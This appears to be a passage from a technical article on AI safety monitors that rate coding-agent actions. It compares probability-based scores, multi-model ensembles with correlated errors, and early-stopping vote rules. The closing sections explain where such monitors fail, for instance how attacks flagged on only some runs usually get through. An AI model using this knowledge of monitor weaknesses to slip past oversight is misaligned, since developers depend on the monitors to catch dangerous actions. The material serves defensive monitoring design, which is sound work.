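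The example makes resampling look better than it would in practice because every harmless action has the same 5% flag rate. A real monitor will flag some harmless actions on 30% of runs, as often as the dangerous ones, and no number of samples can then tell the two apart. The developer should therefore use test data to choose a required number of flags that keeps the false positive rate at a level the reviewers can handle. Even the 2.3% rate in the table would mean about 23,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

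### Reading the score probabilities instead

Sampling is a roundabout way to learn something the model has already computed, namely the probability of each score on the scale. If the software can read those probabilities, it can calculate the average directly:

1. The prompt asks for a bare score, so the first token of the answer is the rating.
2. The software reads the probability of each allowed score.
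3. It divides each one by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose the probabilities are 10% for a 4, 50% for a 5, 20% for a 7 and 20% for a 9. The expected score is 6.1, which a threshold of 6 would flag even though the most likely score is 5. An average of five samples would typically differ from 6.1 by about 0.8. In effect, one pass gives the average of unlimited samples of that bare score. In the earlier error example, one pass would reduce the error to the floor of 0.80, but no further.

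With one-token answers, the compute for the reference session is about 0.68. On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write 10 as two tokens, so the probability of the token "1" covers both 1 and 10. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this problem.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that the expected score is more informative because very different distributions can have the same most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the most thorough comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had four models judge which of two answers was better, on two benchmarks with human preferences. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When the models scored each answer separately without reasoning first, accuracy on the larger benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were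 smaller on that benchmark's safety questions, which are the closest to monitoring: 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Llama.

Most of the improvement came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores for the two answers were equal in 17% of comparisons and Llama's in 35%, and in those cases the expected score picked the better answer about 70% of the time. Where there was no tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. This suggests that the expected score would help a monitor mainly by separating actions that now share a whole-number score. Wang and colleagues compared the expected score only with the single most likely one, so their results don't show that it beats an average of five samples.

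In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage with newer small models. Expected scores tracked human ratings better than the most likely scores did in most of the 30 combinations of model and dataset that gave usable results. Each of the five scoring scales they tried, from three points to a hundred, performed best at least once.

Monitors can apply the same idea to verdicts. Pramod and colleagues tested two guard models (classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe) and used the probability of the "unsafe" token as the score. Each rating took one call of at most 16 output tokens. On decomposition attacks, few harmless sessions scored at the top of the scale, and Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.91. On prompt injections, it reached only 0.80, and Qwen3Guard reached 0.63. As Pramod and colleagues point out, neither model has a category for an assistant that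 follows an instruction its user never gave, and a precise probability does not fix that.

### When the probabilities don't help

Reading probabilities works much less well if the monitor reasons in writing before it scores. By the time it reaches the score, it has committed to one line of reasoning, and the probabilities show only how unsure it is given that reasoning. If $r$ stands for the written reasoning, the noise variance splits into two parts:

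$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid r)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_r\left(\mathbb{E}[s \mid r]\right)$$

Using the expected score removes the variation that remains once the reasoning is fixed, but leaves all of the variation between lines of reasoning, which only fresh samples can reduce.

Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows the distribution of a model's scores. When GPT-4o scored answers without an explanation, its scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. When it wrote a brief explanation first, the standard deviation fell to about 0.3. When Llama explained first on the safety questions, its expected score was less accurate than its most likely score (73.0% against 76.2%).

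A high probability for an answer after reasoning is also a poor sign that the answer is right. In Althoubi's experiments, a higher probability could predict a correct answer when a model's reasoning was off and a wrong answer when the same model's reasoning was on. When votes were weighted by confidence, none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after statistical correction.

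This leaves a choice between a bare score with its probabilities and a reasoned score with several samples. Wang and colleagues tested judges that scored answers and found that, when they used the expected score, results were better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. However, they tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, and Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work by Chiang and Lee that found bare scores worse than reasoned ones. I lean towards the bare score for a monitor that checks every action, mainly because it uses much less compute, but a developer should test both on labelled trajectories.

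The other obstacle is that developers cannot always see a model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, but the provider of a commercial model may return none, or only those of the few most likely tokens. Pramod and colleagues used the top twenty tokens, and used the written verdict instead when none of the verdict words was among them.

A developer who has no probabilities can still estimate the distribution by sampling bare scores. If one request can return five one-token answers, the reference session costs 0.69, almost the same as with a single answer. If each answer needs its own request, it costs 2.60.

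## Averaging ratings from different models

Resampling a model doesn't remove its systematic error, but adding a rating from a different model can help if the two models err in different directions. This takes more compute than resampling the first model, because the second model has to process the whole trajectory itself. It helps less the more often both models make the same mistake.

### How errors cancel

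Suppose an expert would score an action 6.5 and the threshold for flagging is 6. Model A tends to score this kind of action 1.5 points too low, and model B tends to score it 1 point too high. If the developer keeps rerunning model A, the average settles at 5.0 and the action passes. One rating from each model gives an average of about 6.25, so the action is flagged. But if model B also scored such actions 1 point too low, the average would be about 5.25 and the action would still pass.

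The gain can be large. The monitor in the earlier error example had a systematic error of 0.8 points and noise of 0.6, for a typical error of 1.00, and even unlimited repeats left an error of 0.80. The table shows the effect of adding one rating from a second model whose errors are the same size:

| Systematic errors of the two models | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| The same on every action | 0.91 |
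| Unrelated | 0.71 |
| Equal and opposite on every action | 0.42 |

Two ratings with unrelated errors are more accurate than unlimited repeats of one model.

If a model scores every action about a point too low, developers can correct this systematic error by lowering the threshold by a point, without adding a second model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a more careful correction, which uses a statistical model to estimate each judge's severity separately from the difficulty of the items and the quality of the work. An ensemble is worth the extra compute when the errors vary from action to action, for example when a model is too lenient only with agents that work in a test environment.

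### How correlation limits the gain

Take $n$ models whose errors all have the same variance $v$ across actions, counting systematic error and noise together, and suppose every pair of models has errors with correlation $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$ the models always err together, and at $\rho = 0$ their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average combines $n$ variances of $v$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho v$, divided by $n^2$:

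$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \frac{v}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho v = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks only the last term, so $\rho v$ remains however many there are. The same result can be put as the number of fully independent raters that would do equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This number can never exceed $1/\rho$:

| Models | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
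|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Repeats of one model follow the same formula. Two runs have the same systematic error, so the correlation between their errors equals the fraction of the error variance that is systematic, which is 0.64 in the example above. Adding a second model of the same quality therefore reduces the error of the average more than adding a repeat if the two models' errors correlate at less than 0.64. When a model has almost no noise, the errors of its repeats correlate at nearly 1, and almost any second model of similar quality is a better choice than a repeat.

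### Apollo Research's comparison of 16 models

The most direct evidence on monitors comes from a July 2026 study by Apollo Research, in which 16 models rated 2,904 coding-agent trajectories for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers started from real coding sessions, some from their own collection and some from a public dataset called SWE-chat. An editing agent inserted one failure into each session, and a filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible. There were five failure modes:

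- exposed credentials
- exposed personal data
- deletions the user had not authorized
- failures to follow instructions
- a broad group of safety and security problems

Each monitor received the whole trajectory and the rubric for one failure mode, but no information about what the editing agent had inserted or where.

Apollo Research compared the scores with reference scores in two ways. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely a monitor's ordering of the trajectories matches the reference ordering, with 1 for a perfect match. It matters when reviewers want the 50 worst trajectories. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference score in points, and it matters when every score above a fixed threshold triggers a review. A model that scores every trajectory one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation.

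Claude models often identified a violation but then discounted it because the work looked local or internal. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate violations as severely as production incidents, whatever the context.

In one trajectory, the user had asked the agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline. The reference score was 8. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7. Their average is 6, and no weighted average could have reached 8 because all three scores were too low. In another trajectory, the agent committed a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, and the same three models gave 3, 1 and 7, respectively. Gemini's score was too low and the other two were too high, but GPT-5.5's error was so large that the average, 3.7, is further from the reference score than either Claude's or Gemini's score.

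Across the whole dataset, averaging ratings from different models beat averaging repeated ratings from the same model, most clearly on mean absolute error. Smaller models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gained the most from repeats. The largest models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, gained little because their scores varied less from run to run. Even for small models, a second call to a different model was better than a second call to the same one in almost every case.

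Correlated errors help explain this. Error correlations reached 0.78 within the Claude family, and the correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.76. By the formula above, two equally good models with an error correlation of 0.78 are worth only 1.12 independent raters. The Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. The trajectory rankings from Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also agreed more closely with each other (0.93) than any model's ranking did with the reference (at most 0.90), so agreement between these two models is weak evidence that either is right. The best pairs and trios all combined models from different families.

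### What the ensembles cost and gain

Apollo Research recommends six monitors at different prices. The table gives the July 2026 price of each rating, or set of ratings, and the total cost for 100,000 trajectories. "High" and "off" are settings for the model's built-in reasoning.

| Monitor | Per trajectory | 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | $0.04 | $4,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) and GPT-5.4 Nano (high) | $0.044 | $4,400 |
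| Sonnet 5 (off) | $0.19 | $19,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high), GPT-5.4 (off) and Sonnet 5 (off) | $0.34 | $34,000 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | $0.42 | $42,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 (all high) | $0.89 | $89,000 |

The last trio had the highest rank correlation, at 0.92. Opus 4.8 alone reached 0.90, and adding only GPT-5.5 raised that to 0.91. Sonnet 5 with reasoning off reached 0.89 for less than half the price of Opus. For 100,000 trajectories, the trio costs $47,000 more than Opus alone. The gain from 0.90 to 0.92 is a little more useful than it looks, because it reduces the share of variation in the ranks that the scores leave unexplained from about 19% to 15%, but most developers could probably find a better use for the extra money.

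GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error of any single model, at 0.90 points. Averaging its ratings with those of Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. In Apollo Research's later study of monitoring prompts, which used three other models, telling a monitor not to write out its reasoning raised the error by 0.25 points, about three times the reduction from the best trio. Removing the severity rubric raised it by 0.08, as much as the trio had reduced it. A developer should therefore improve the prompt before paying for more models.

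The cheap pair is easier to justify because GPT-5.4 Nano adds only $400 to the bill for 100,000 trajectories. Apollo Research advises against using either GPT-5.4 Nano or Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but both appear in recommended or top-scoring ensembles. A mediocre rater can still improve an average if its errors differ enough from the other models' errors.

Choosing a different model for each failure mode might give some of the benefit of an ensemble without the extra compute. In the prompt study, Sonnet 4.6 had a mean absolute error of 0.41 on unauthorized deletions, against 0.71 for GPT-5.4. On failures to follow instructions, GPT-5.4 was more accurate, with an error of 0.79 against 1.39 for Sonnet 4.6. A developer who runs a separate check for each failure mode could use the more accurate model for each and still need only one rating per check.

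### Limits of the Apollo results

The reference scores also came from models. Apollo Research ran each trajectory through several models and several rounds of scoring and correction, with the details of the inserted failure available, and refined this pipeline until its scores matched the researchers' own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. A monitor therefore does well when its scores match the pipeline's, even where the pipeline is wrong. This may favour ensembles, because the pipeline also combines several models. An average of several models could match its scores more closely than a single model does, without being more accurate.

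Apollo Research also chose the best pairs and trios on the same trajectories it used to score them. Sixteen models can form 560 trios, so the top score will be partly due to luck. With 2,904 trajectories, chance shifts a rank correlation near 0.9 by only about 0.004, so selection probably accounts for a small part of the gain. Apollo Research describes the results as an upper bound on what ensembles add.

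The study graded finished trajectories, which creates a larger uncertainty for blocking monitors. A monitor that rates one action at a time has not seen what happens next, so the errors of such monitors may correlate differently. The study also measured agreement on severity and did not report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Only 45 of the 2,904 trajectories had a reference score of 10, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 could come mostly from better ordering of mild failures, which would not help reviewers find the few sessions that matter most.

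### Equal calls are not equal budgets

Apollo Research compared ensembles with repeated samples using equal numbers of calls, but prompt caching makes a repeat cheaper than a call to a new model, which cannot reuse the first model's stored states. In the reference session, adding a second model of equal price raises the cost from 1.00 to 2.00. Adding a second sample from the same model raises it to 1.32 if one request returns both answers, or to 1.80 if each answer needs its own request.

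For the price of two models, a developer can buy four samples of one model through a single request. The table applies this to the error example, in which noise makes up 36% of the error variance:

| Ratings of each action | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One model, once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One model, twice in one request | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| One model, twice in separate requests | 1.80 | 0.91 |
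| One model, four times in one request | 1.96 | 0.85 |
| Two models, error correlation 0.56 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Two models, unrelated errors | 2.00 | 0.71 |

For the same number of calls, adding a second model helps more than resampling the first at either correlation. For the same compute budget, it helps more only if the two models' errors have a correlation below 0.46. If each sample needs its own request, the limit stays at 0.64.

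Caching matters less for large models, because their ratings vary little between samples. If noise made up only 10% of the error variance, four samples would still leave a typical error of 0.96. Adding a second model would reduce the error more if the correlation between the two models were below 0.85, as it is even for two Claude models (0.78). Resampling is therefore most worthwhile with a small, noisy monitor on an interface that returns several answers at once. Pramod and colleagues took only one sample per rating from each of their two commercial models, because the provider did not return several at once.

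In practice, the models in an ensemble rarely cost the same. At the December 2026 prices given earlier, the reference session costs about $0.62 with Claude Opus 5.5. A second Opus sample needs its own request and adds about $0.42, while a rating from Gemini 3.8 Flash adds about $0.14. Adding the Gemini rating is therefore better value if the model is accurate enough.

An equal-weight average of two models beats the better one only if

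$$\frac{v_1 + v_2 + 2\rho\sqrt{v_1 v_2}}{4} < v_1$$

where $v_1$ is the better model's error variance and $v_2$ the worse one's. With unrelated errors, the worse model's typical error can be up to 1.73 times the better model's. At a correlation of 0.56 the limit is 1.26 times, and at 0.78 it is 1.12 times. Beyond these limits, the average is worse than the better model alone, and the developer has paid more for it.

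### How similar models' errors are

Research outside monitoring has mostly found that different models' errors are highly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and on a second leaderboard so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

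Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' remaining mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Their measure includes the probabilities models assign to each answer.

More recent studies have estimated how many independent raters a panel of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent raters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent raters of the same accuracy. Item difficulty explained only a small part of this shortfall. Asking the models to reason step by step raised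 the correlation to 0.46.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an even higher correlation among strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters, though they came from different companies.

| Raters | Average error correlation | Worth in independent raters |
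|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges (five small open-weight models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The ten small judges, also from Hossain and colleagues, had the most independent errors, but they were right only about 63% of the time. The errors of frontier and small models were weakly correlated, at about 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent raters from 1.9 to 3.8. On general preference questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%). On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. The majority vote of the three frontier models was 68.0% accurate, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

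The evidence on whether using models from different families is enough is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, measured error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found almost no difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Apollo Research's strong family pattern may reflect its severity scale, since models from one company could share habits in how they grade harm. The other studies mostly counted right and wrong answers, so their correlations are not directly comparable with Apollo's.

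Using a different type of model does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. On one classifier's most confident errors, language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

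In a setting closer to monitoring, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, used three models from different families to judge whether an attack had succeeded in each of 2,996 agent trajectories. Any two of them agreed on 93% to 95% of the trajectories. When one of the three judged a smaller sample twice, it gave the same verdict both times on only 90%. Replacing one model with another therefore changed no larger a share of verdicts than rerunning the same model did. The three models may have agreed because they were usually right or because they made the same mistakes, and these results don't show which.

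### When the best single model wins

Correlated errors can make a large panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question usually picked the same wrong option, so the vote missed some answers that individual models got right. Kohli's panel beat its best member on one of four datasets, by 0.2 points, and lost on the other three by up to 6.5. Giving more accurate models more weight barely helped. In *SynthAVE*, however, a panel equivalent to only 2.6 independent raters outperformed every member.

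Differences in quality probably explain some of these results. A panel does well when its members are about equally good and make mistakes on different cases, but a few weaker members with shared errors can outvote the best one. The best member is also easy to identify afterwards if every case is labelled. A developer without labels might pick the wrong model, and averaging offers some protection against that.

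Differences among monitors matter even when they share a base model. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor.

### Choosing the members

A developer can measure most of what matters on a few hundred labelled actions:

1. Have each candidate model rate every action once, and subtract the expert's score.
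2. Calculate each model's typical error, and the correlation between the errors of each pair.
3. Shortlist pairs whose errors are similar in size and weakly correlated.
4. Test the shortlist on other labelled actions, against the best single model with the same budget.

Kohli's estimates of a panel's value stabilized after about 200 items. For a monitor, those items need to include enough dangerous actions, because correlations measured mostly on harmless actions provide little evidence about whether the models miss the same dangerous ones.

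A low average correlation between judges can hide a serious weakness. Hossain and colleagues altered the labels in a dataset so that one group of judges failed together on certain items. The panel was then estimated to be equivalent to 6.0 independent raters, up from 3.4, even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. A monitoring ensemble could have the same problem if several members missed one type of attack but differed on everything else.

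When two candidate judges are otherwise equal, the one from a different model family than the agent is the safer choice. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more lenient towards agents from its own family, by 2.4 percentage points relative to the other two judges.

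## Stopping when the ratings agree

Resampling and ensembles, as described so far, collect the same number of ratings for every action. Most actions don't need that many. Yagubyan measured how often a model judge changes its verdict and found that a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time, while the least stable items needed far more calls to settle. With early stopping, the developer collects ratings one at a time, or in small groups, and stops once the verdict is clear enough.

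### When the result can no longer change

The safest stopping rule changes no verdict at all. In a best-of-five vote, three matching verdicts decide the result, because the other two can't outvote them. Suppose each run says "safe" with probability 0.95. The first three runs agree 85.75% of the time, the vote needs a fourth run 12.90% of the time, and it needs all five 1.35% of the time. The average number of calls is

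$$3(0.8575) + 4(0.1290) + 5(0.0135) = 3.16$$

Less certain cases take longer. If 70% of runs say "safe", the average is 3.89 calls, and with an even split it is 4.13.

The rule saves less if the developer blocks an action on fewer than three flags, as the earlier section on resampling suggested for disguised attacks. Clearing a harmless action then takes more "safe" votes:

| Flags needed to block, out of five | "Safe" votes needed to allow | Average calls on a harmless action |
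|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.52 |

Score averages also take more samples to decide than votes. With a threshold of 6, five scores must add up to at least 30 for a flag. After three scores, the last two can add anything from 2 to 20, so the developer can stop only if the first three total 9 or less, or 28 or more. The developer could therefore stop after three scores of 3 but would have to keep sampling after three scores of 4.

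### The Beta rule

Saving more calls means accepting some risk that the early result differs from the full vote. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced an influential rule of this kind, called Adaptive-Consistency:

1. After each call, count the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$.
2. Let $q$ be the unknown share of runs that would favour the leader over the runner-up. Before any votes, treat every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes, $q$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$.
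3. Calculate the probability that $q$ is above one half, so that the leader would also win an unlimited vote.
4. Stop if that probability exceeds a threshold, which Aggarwal and colleagues set at 95%.

For $n$ unanimous votes, the probability is $1 - 0.5^{\,n+1}$. Three votes give 93.75%, just short of the threshold, and four give 96.9%. With one dissenting vote, the majority needs six votes to reach the threshold, and with two it needs eight.

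In a best-of-five vote, this rule is worse than stopping at three matching verdicts, because it always needs at least four calls. Aggarwal and colleagues designed it for much larger budgets. They tested it on 17 reasoning and coding datasets with three models, using up to 40 samples per problem outside the coding tasks. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule used 10 samples on average instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%.

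The 95% is an average over all the values that $q$ might have, and it can be far too optimistic for a close case. If a monitor flags an action on 55% of runs, four "safe" votes in a row have a 4.1% chance and four flags in a row have a 9.2% chance. When the rule stops after four votes on such an action, it has the wrong majority 31% of the time. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, point out that the Beta threshold doesn't necessarily limit the error rate. They also describe a stricter rule, PPR-1v1, that does. With two possible verdicts and $n$ unanimous votes, it stops when

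$$\frac{n+1}{2^n} \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of picking the wrong majority. At 5%, this takes eight unanimous votes, twice as many as the Beta rule.

A developer can also replace the assumption that every value of $q$ is equally likely. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses prior knowledge of how often a model's answers occur. A monitor's logs would probably show that it almost never flags most actions, so one or two "safe" votes might be enough to approve an action. But a rare attack that looks like ordinary work would be approved just as quickly.

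### The agreement window

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which doesn't need the probability calculation. The method draws samples in small groups called windows. If every answer in a window is the same, sampling stops and the method returns that answer. Otherwise the model produces another window. If the budget runs out before any window is unanimous, the method returns the most common answer among all the samples.

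With windows of five samples and a limit of 40, GPT-4 used 8.0 samples per problem on a set of school maths problems and kept its accuracy of 89.29%. On harder competition problems, with windows of eight and a limit of 64, it used 42.4 samples per problem and again lost no accuracy.

Li and colleagues estimate that a unanimous window of eight contradicts the model's usual answer at most 0.2% of the time. Their normal approximation gives too low a figure here. A verdict that the model gives just under half the time fills a window of eight with probability $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%, and each new window is another chance for this to happen. The error is still small for a window of eight. A window of three, which is more likely to fit a monitor's compute budget, would be unanimous for such a verdict 12.5% of the time.

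### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) relates current stopping rules to this kind of testing. For a monitor, the hypotheses are that the action is dangerous and that it is harmless. The test suits safety decisions because the developer can set a separate limit for each kind of error.

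Suppose every vote is right 90% of the time, on dangerous and harmless actions alike. A flag is then nine times as likely if the action is dangerous, and a "safe" vote is nine times as likely if it is harmless. After $f$ flags and $s$ "safe" votes, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger is

$$\Lambda = 9^{\,f-s}$$

so only the lead matters. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable share of harmless actions blocked, here 1%, and $\beta$ the acceptable share of dangerous actions missed, here 0.1%. Wald's limits are

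$$\text{block if } \Lambda \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 99.9, \qquad \text{allow if } \Lambda \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \approx \frac{1}{990}$$

A lead of two flags gives 81, which is too low to block the action, so blocking takes a lead of three, which gives 729. A lead of three "safe" votes gives 1/729, which is not low enough to allow the action, so allowing it takes a lead of four.

The leads are larger than the error limits require, so the test makes fewer errors than the developer allowed. It would block 0.14% of harmless actions and miss 0.015% of dangerous ones, using an average of 4.99 calls for a harmless action and 3.75 for a dangerous one. A fixed best-of-five vote, with each call also 90% accurate, would misjudge 0.86% of each kind. For about the same number of calls on harmless actions, the sequential test makes a sixth as many false blocks and far fewer misses, because it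 takes more votes only when the votes conflict. About 3% of harmless actions would need more than eight votes, so a blocking monitor also needs a cap on votes and a rule for what to do when it reaches the cap.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation but weights each answer by the model's confidence in it. When there are two possible verdicts, a vote with confidence $C$ multiplies the odds of that verdict by $C/(1-C)$. A vote at 90% confidence multiplies the odds by 9, as in the example, but a vote at 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. Sampling stops when the leading answer's probability passes a threshold.

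### Results on reasoning problems

Researchers tested nearly all these rules on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, not on safety ratings. Many of those questions have one right answer and many possible wrong ones, and Li and colleagues based their method on the conjecture that wrong answers differ from each other while right ones agree. When the only verdicts are "safe" and "dangerous", all wrong votes are the same, so unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer for a monitor than for a maths solver.

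Aghazadeh and colleagues compared several rules on five benchmarks with two small open-weight models and a limit of 16 calls. Their own method, Confidence-Guided Early Stopping, cut the average from 16.0 calls to 6.7 while keeping accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. The other rules in the table also lost about 0.4 points on average. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the hardest case for all of them:

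| Rule | Average calls, all benchmarks | Average calls on GPQA | Change in accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 votes | 16.0 | 16.0 | – |
| Agreement window of 8 | 12.5 | 15.2 | −2.0 points |
| Agreement window of 4 | 9.1 | 12.9 | −2.0 points |
| Beta rule | 8.6 | 12.4 | −1.9 points |
| Confidence-Guided Early Stopping | 6.7 | 12.4 | −2.1 points |

Early stopping probably didn't cause the whole loss on GPQA. When eight answers match, the other eight can at most tie them, yet the window of eight lost as much as the other rules. Some other difference in how the methods handled answers or ties seems a more likely explanation. The confidence-weighted method's saving may also be slightly overstated, because Aghazadeh and colleagues chose its threshold using accuracy on the same benchmarks.

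A later comparison favours the simplest rule. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers from a small Qwen model for each of 80 school maths problems and 80 competition problems, then replayed many stopping rules on the same answers. A window of three matched the accuracy of all 16 votes on both sets, averaging 4.3 calls on the easier problems and 6.0 on the harder ones. A rule with a proven error limit averaged 15.8 of the 16 calls on each set.

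Strict guarantees require many samples when the vote is close. Liu and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, the number of samples needed grows at least with the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of calls, whatever stopping rule the developer uses.

Their own method can therefore return no answer when the budget appears too small to separate the leading answers. It answered 81% of the school problems with 93.8% accuracy, while the full vote answered all of them with 88.8% accuracy. On the competition problems it answered only half, with 82.5% accuracy. The full vote would also have been right on 10 of the 15 school problems and 26 of the 40 competition problems that the method left unanswered. For a monitor, each unanswered case would need another check or human review.

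### A test on safety ratings

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) is the closest test to safety monitoring. It screened text for self-harm risk with a chain of three model reviewers that could each answer "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". After every round of votes, the software estimated a plausible range for how often the reviewer would give each label. It dropped any label whose range fell entirely below the leading label's, and stopped when one label was left. If the budget ran out first, the case went to the next reviewer and finally to a person.

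On 161 chatbot responses, this method wrongly flagged 4 of the 42 safe responses it classified (9.5%), while a single call wrongly flagged 7 of 44 (15.9%). These counts are too small to tell a real improvement from chance. The chain with just one vote per reviewer wrongly flagged 5 of 44. The adaptive method used 80 to 90 calls per response, so nearly all the extra compute went to removing about one more false alarm.

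Adaptive sampling caught no more of the dangerous cases than a single call did, with a miss rate of 28.3% for both. More votes didn't help on a second set either, where every version that reached decisions missed the same five of 50 posts from a suicide-support forum. Karnam and Joshi attribute many of the misses to doubtful labels. For example, two of the five posts explicitly deny any suicidal intent, and another comes from someone asking how to help a person in crisis.

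The system wasted the most calls when its budget was too small. With a limit of 50 votes per reviewer, no label could gain a large enough lead, so the system made up to 150 calls on each of the 161 cases and then sent them all to a person.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) studies another related task, checking whether an agent's work meets written criteria. Repeated votes helped, more so on coding tasks, but most of the gain came from the first few votes.

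### A confidently wrong monitor stops early

Votes from one model share its systematic error, so they are not independent evidence about whether an action is dangerous. This undermines the error limits in Wald's test, which assume that votes on every dangerous action are right 90% of the time. The table keeps the same leads, three to block and four to allow, and changes only how often the monitor flags one particular dangerous action:

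| Runs that flag the dangerous action | Chance that the test allows it | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.015% | 3.7 |
| 70% | 3.1% | 7.0 |
| 50% | 43% | 12.0 |
| 30% | 92% | 8.7 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 5.0 |

The developer asked for a miss rate of 0.1%, but an attack that the monitor detects on 30% of runs gets through 92% of the time. An attack that it detects on only 10% of runs looks the same as a harmless action and takes the same five calls. Early stopping therefore uses most of its calls on actions that the monitor rates inconsistently, and very few on attacks that it misses every time.

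Stricter statistics don't remove this problem. The test in *CITE* (2026) limits the rate of false certification no matter when the developer stops, but it certifies the model's most common answer, which can still be wrong. Weighting answers by the model's confidence can make the problem worse. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that if the model's confidence favours a wrong answer strongly enough, the right answer's score tends to zero as samples accumulate.

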